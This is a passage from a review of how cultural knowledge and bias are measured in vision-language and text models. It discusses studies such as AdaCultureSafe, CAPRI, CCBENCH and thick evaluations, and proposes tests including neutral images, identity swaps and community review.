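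Accuracy was 7.64 points lower on average for the altered images. Nearly all the drops for the UK and the US were below 15 points, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 58 points for the cultures it had learned less about. A model that has learned a dish well apparently relies less on the diner's face to identify it. Missing knowledge and unequal treatment are connected here, and better knowledge of Azerbaijani clothing, for example, might reduce both.

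Some of the drop may come from damage the image generator did to the pictures. When the new face resembled the country's majority population, accuracy fell by only 2.04 points, which suggests that editing alone did little harm. But these edits also changed less of the picture, so the comparison is imperfect.

Other biases depend on knowledge the model already has. A model can put pyramids in every story about Egypt only if it has learned that Egypt has pyramids.

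### Familiar names and symbols in children's stories

In *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) had five open VLMs write children's stories for 42 nationalities. Each prompt combined an image with a request for a story about a concept such as honesty, written for a child of one nationality (e.g. "a Canadian kid"). The researchers then looked for the words that most distinguished each nationality's stories from the rest.

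For the model Gemma 3 12B, these words included "pharaoh", "Nile" and "pyramids" for Egypt, and "maple", "hockey" and "moose" for Canada. Each word has a real connection to its country, so the stories could pass a check for a culture-specific element. Most of the characters' names were those of ethnic majorities, such as Priya and Arjun in India. A check for an Indian name would give every such story a 1, however rarely minority names appeared.

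The word lists do not show how common these elements were, since a word can distinguish Egyptian stories while appearing in only a minority of them. The pictures may also have contributed, because they changed with the nationality. The researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "kindness for a Canadian kid".

Ratings of 50 stories per model suggest that the writing was inoffensive but shallow. These are the averages, out of 10, for the models with the highest and lowest overall scores:

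| Quality | Gemma 3 12B | SmolVLM2 2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful representation | 8.26 | 5.82 |
| Stereotype avoidance | 7.86 | 6.16 |
| Cultural nuance | 5.10 | 2.04 |
| Insider perspective | 4.34 | 2.24 |

The raters were a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and two people with knowledge of several cultures. They could not be insiders to all 42 nationalities. Outsiders can miss a stereotype that a member of the culture would notice, so the scores for stereotype avoidance may be too high.

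### Matching faces with countries

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, tested associations more directly, using four older models that match images with text instead of writing answers. Each model received a photograph of a face and a sentence for each of eight to ten countries, such as "A person from China". It chose the sentence whose numerical representation was most similar to the image's. If *Iᵢ* is image *i* and *Tⱼ* is the sentence for country *j*, the share of *N* images matched with country *C* is

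$$R_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{j}\, \text{sim}(I_i, T_j) = C\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the chosen country is *C* and 0 otherwise.

BLIP-2 matched 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the options included Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. It matched 67% of white faces with the United States.

The researchers then added traits to the sentences, as in "A talented person from Kenya". They report that BLIP-2 linked all the negative traits to the Democratic Republic of Congo when the face was Black, but in their detailed results the country came first for only four of the six negative traits. It also came first for two of the six positive ones, and its highest share, 91%, was for "hardworking". For South Asian faces, the trait made little difference. BLIP-2 chose Bhutan most often for 11 of the 12 traits, including "smart",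 "honest", "lazy" and "violent". The better-supported finding is that BLIP-2 reduced a large and varied group of people to one country.

A face does not establish anyone's nationality, and these models could not decline to answer. A VLM that writes answers could reply that the nationality is unclear. The test therefore reveals associations within the models but does not show how often users would see them. Teaching a model more facts about Bhutan would not necessarily remove such an association, and a content check would not detect it unless an item depended on it.

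### The same hit rate with different precision

The second premise, that the benchmark measures the relevant knowledge, does not fully hold even when the references are complete and every hit reflects recognition. Part of knowing a culture is knowing when an image gives no evidence of it, and a content check cannot test this because it uses only images that show a cultural element.

Suppose that two models each name the expected element in 70 of 100 culturally marked images. They then caption 100 images with no cultural cue, such as a plain white cup on a table. Model A adds an unwarranted cultural claim to 5 of these captions, calling the cup a traditional Japanese tea bowl, for example. Model B does so in 40. Precision is the share of the models' cultural claims that are correct:

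$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{correct claims} + \text{unwarranted claims}}$$

| | Hits on 100 marked images | Unwarranted claims on 100 neutral images | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 5 | 70% | 70 / 75 = 93% |
| Model B | 70 | 40 | 70% | 70 / 110 = 64% |

The calculation assumes that both models gave generic descriptions of the 30 marked images they missed. If they had instead named the wrong culture in all 30, precision would fall to 67% for model A and 50% for model B.

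Precision also depends on the mix of images. If users upload nine neutral images for every marked one, model A's precision falls to 61% and model B's to 16%, although neither model has changed. It is therefore useful to also report the rate of unwarranted claims, which is 5% for model A and 40% for model B.

A developer who optimises only for the hit rate could push a model towards B's behaviour. Guessing a culture whenever an image is ambiguous will sometimes produce a hit, and a test without neutral images does not penalise wrong guesses.

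### Knowledge and respect in AdaCultureSafe

The third premise concerns what a model does with its knowledge. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this premise on text-only models in *AdaCultureSafe*. They gathered about 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries. For each description, a language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about the facts and five offensive questions that invited the tested models to disparage the custom. Two automated graders scored how respectful the replies were, and their scores agreed closely with people's.

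| Model | Factual questions correct | Respect score (out of 100) | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 55.6 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7% | 54.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 59.9 | 0.02 |

Models that answered factual questions about a custom correctly did not give more respectful answers when a user attacked it. When asked to criticise Vietnamese ancestor worship, Llama complied and wrote that the practice could be seen as a "moral failing". Qwen2.5 answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly for both Afghanistan and Canada, but its respect score was 51.4 for Afghanistan and 71.1 for Canada. Some of that gap may come from differences between the offensive questions for the two countries.

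The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each custom had only five factual questions and most answers were correct, so the knowledge scores hardly vary and any relationship is hard to detect. Kang and colleagues also compared the customs that models knew best with those they knew least and found no significant difference in respect, but the second group was small because over 90% of customs were in the well-known range.

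They also trained Llama to prefer respectful replies that used cultural knowledge over offensive or generic ones. Its respect score rose by 12 points, while its accuracy on the factual questions rose by 0.2. A benchmark of cultural knowledge would have shown almost none of this improvement.

The researchers attribute the gain to tying replies to knowledge. Training the model to be polite might also have worked, since two of the three kinds of rejected reply were offensive. The training examples covered only Chinese customs, yet respect scores rose for every country, by 9.5 to 14.7 points. The model must have learned a way of responding that carries over between cultures, because it could not have learned Mexican customs from Chinese examples.

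### Inferring a user's background without using it

A model may also fail to use its cultural knowledge when nobody is being offensive. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with VLMs and units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 172 images of things such as thermometers and rooms, and almost 5,000 conversations with users from ten countries. In one conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature it shows. The answer should be in Celsius, but for an American user it should be in Fahrenheit.

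With one such clue, the best model in each family inferred the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's background. Telling them to work out the background before answering removed most of the gap in the larger models, but smaller ones still had trouble.

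The models therefore had both pieces of knowledge but often did not combine them. They would have scored high on a test of either piece alone. This failure is fairly easy to correct, because changing the prompt was enough for the larger models.

Miao and colleagues also asked the questions with no clues. Qwen3-VL 32B guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, yet the models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars. A user in Iran or Brazil would get the right unit for temperature but the wrong currency, so calling the models' defaults "Western" or "American" is too simple.

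Units are a safe choice for this test because almost everyone in a country uses the same ones. Customs vary much more within a country. The researchers warn that adapting too much to a user's apparent culture can perpetuate stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) raises a similar concern that adapting to cultural norms can lead systems to portray cultures reductively.

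### Generic answers that look like fairness

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) allows for this variation by testing whether text-only models notice which customs an individual follows. The researchers created 60 fictional users from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Nepali. Each user accepts some of their culture's values and rejects others. One Afghan norm is hesitating to ask a doctor questions, which the researchers link to politeness and respect for authority.

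The model first receives 18 earlier conversations that reveal the user's habits without naming the culture, and then a health question. An automated grader checks whether the advice accommodates the norms that the user follows and leaves aside those that the user avoids. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Information in the prompt | Accommodated norms the user follows | Left aside norms the user avoids |
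|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations added | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Norms stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

In the first row, GPT-5.2 had no information about the user but still scored 47.3% in the last column, which the researchers call "stereotype resistance", so it cannot have been responding to that person's wishes. Advice that never mentions family elders automatically suits someone who does not want them involved. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly conclude that the models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their default answers contain few cultural markers.

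A test that only penalises stereotypes would reward such answers, even though they leave out the customs of everyone who does follow them. That is erasure. The researchers guard against this by combining the follow rate *F* and the avoid rate *A* in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{2FA}{F + A}$$

With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 scores only 0.115, because one high rate cannot make up for a very low one.

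The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.2 helped write the conversations, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, including its own. On a sample of 50 responses, it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The gap between the two columns is probably too large for grading errors alone to explain.

### Automated detection of stereotypes

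A developer might add an automated grader to flag the stereotypes that a content check misses. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, tested how well text-only models do this for the United States, the Netherlands and China. The models had to decide whether a statement was a recognised stereotype in a given country. All 728 statements contained a stereotype that people recognise somewhere in the world. For example, the dataset's annotators judged the claim that Mexicans are lazy to be a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the other two countries.

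The four models answered "yes" far too often. With English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 identified only 13% of the statements that Americans do not recognise as stereotypes, and the best model, Mistral, identified 20.5%. A developer therefore could not rely on the models to tell which stereotypes are familiar in which country. The errors do not mean that the models would flag harmless text, because every statement makes a sweeping claim about a group.

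The results also depended on the language of the prompt. Mistral's 20.5% rose to 27.7% with a Dutch prompt and 42.2% with a Chinese one, although the question was still about the United States. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that English prompts often led to generic reasoning that ignored the country. They suspect that safety training, which developers do mostly in English, makes the models treat any stereotype as a problem everywhere, but they did not isolate this cause.

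### The case for thick evaluations

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, question whether fixed categories can capture these problems. Like CURE, they distinguish between thin and thick. In their usage, a thin evaluation covers what an image visibly contains, and a thick one covers what the image means to the people it represents.

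Their study used image generators and 37 participants, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts based on their own experience, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The participants commented individually on the resulting images, without a definition of "good representation" from the researchers, and then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours.

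From these discussions, the researchers identified five things that people look for:

| Dimension | Question | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | The generators could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | No beaches in any image of Sri Lanka, an island |
| Specificity | Does it fit this group in particular? | A sari in a northern Indian style instead of a Marathi one |
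| Coherence | Do the elements belong together? | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What does the image suggest? | Beards on every Pakistani man |

Only the first dimension suits a yes-or-no score well, because people can check, for example, whether an image matches the real Lotus Tower. The others depend on social knowledge that may be hard to put into words, and some participants could only say that an image had the wrong "vibe".

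The beards show how a set of images can mislead even when each one is plausible. Many Pakistani men have beards, so a checker who scored the pictures one at a time would have had no reason to object. But one participant pointed out that another man in the room had no beard, and felt that the images repeated a Western view of the country.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Some Pakistani participants preferred modern, flattering images, while others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles they saw every day. A participant from Kashmir said that images of women in hijabs, which might add diversity elsewhere, showed the majority there. A reference answer would favour the view of whoever wrote it.

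Qadri and colleagues conclude that there should be "congruence" between what an evaluation is supposed to measure and how it measures it. This is an argument about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A check for the Lotus Tower is a good measure of whether a generator can draw that building, but a much less valid measure of whether Sri Lankans would feel well represented.

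#### The cost of interpretation

Workshops are impractical for evaluating every model, because they take weeks to organise and a company may release several versions in a year. The results are also hard to repeat. Participants changed their minds as they talked, so another group might reach different conclusions about the same images.

Participants may also not know the customs of their whole country. Some from one part of Pakistan had never heard how people elsewhere in the country celebrate Nauroz, a new year festival. The researchers do not claim that their participants represent whole countries. The study also did not score the same images with a conventional benchmark, so it does not measure how much such a benchmark would have missed.

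Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is hard to scale or generalise, and they propose using it alongside thin evaluation. Quick, repeatable checks would still cover factual matters such as landmarks, while communities would help to define and judge the rest. This division seems sensible, though they leave open which qualities belong on which side. Missingness, for instance, could become part of thin evaluation once a workshop has identified what is absent. After Sri Lankans have pointed out the lack of beaches, a program can check for beaches in later images.

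### Tests to use alongside a content check

A similar division could also work for VLMs. Three of the tests below require few enough resources to repeat with each release, and their results can help determine what the fourth, community review, should examine.

#### Neutral images

The test of models A and B needs images without cultural cues. A cup that looks plain to one person may be recognisably Turkish to another, so people from several cultures should screen the images. The test should also record which cultures the model adds. If 35 of model B's 40 unwarranted claims mention Japan, a developer can look for the source of that pattern in the training data. With only 100 images, a measured rate of 5% has a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which is still narrow enough to distinguish it from 40%.

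Mwesigwa (2025) argues in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* that evaluators should start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" For a caption, this means asking whether the situation calls for cultural information. Neutral images test the clearest cases where it does not.

#### Identity and context swaps

An identity swap keeps the object and changes the person, as in the kimchi experiment. The correct answer is easy to define because the name of a dish does not depend on who is eating it. A developer can report the hit rate for each group of people and treat any large difference as an error.

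In a context swap, a model sees the same person in different settings. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, varied the religious, national and economic setting and asked six open VLMs about the moral, ethical and political values of the people pictured. Qwen2.5-VL more often attributed values related to care to people in a Christian church, and values related to loyalty and sanctity to the same people in a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. Molmo hardly changed its answers between religious settings, although it recognised the setting in more than half of the images. Recognising a setting and drawing conclusions about the person in it are evidently separate behaviours, and a content check covers only the first.

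The fair answer is less clear. The researchers compared the models' answers with international surveys and found three recurring mismatches. In one, the relationship between wealth and respect for authority was the reverse of that in the surveys. The other two appeared only when the person looked Middle Eastern. But even a model that matched the surveys perfectly would be judging an individual by a group average, and the person in the temple could be a tourist. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, declined to answer in more than 90% of cases, which may be the better response.

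#### Repeated sampling

To detect a narrow portrayal like the bearded men, a developer has to make the same request many times and look at the results together. Suppose 20% of a country's people have names associated with minorities. If a model's names were drawn in proportion to the population, the chance of getting no minority name in 20 stories would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A set of 20 stories with none would therefore be good evidence that the model underrepresents minority names.

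Mwesigwa expects this kind of narrowing because language models produce frequent expressions more readily than rare ones. But the images need not always match the population. The debate about flattering and realistic images of Pakistan shows that people may want something other than a statistical sample.

Repetition also helps separate bias from random variation. In the study of context swaps, Howard and colleagues measured how little the lists of values overlapped from one setting to another. By this measure, LLaVA seemed the most sensitive to culture in most tests, but its answers varied almost as much when the setting stayed the same. This random variation accounted for at least 98% of the apparent effect.

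#### Community review

Reviewers from the culture should see sets of outputs as well as single ones, including captions of neutral images and answers from the swap tests. They also need a way to report problems they weren't asked about. The representatives of the five African communities found forced and out-of-place details in the stories they read, and they might not have been able to record these on a form with only "correct" and "offensive" boxes.

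Some objections will remain matters of judgement, but others can become new test items. For the boating scene, a developer could show a VLM the picture and ask whether anything in it would be unusual at a gurdwara. The reference answer would be "boating", and an ordinary content check could score the VLM's response.
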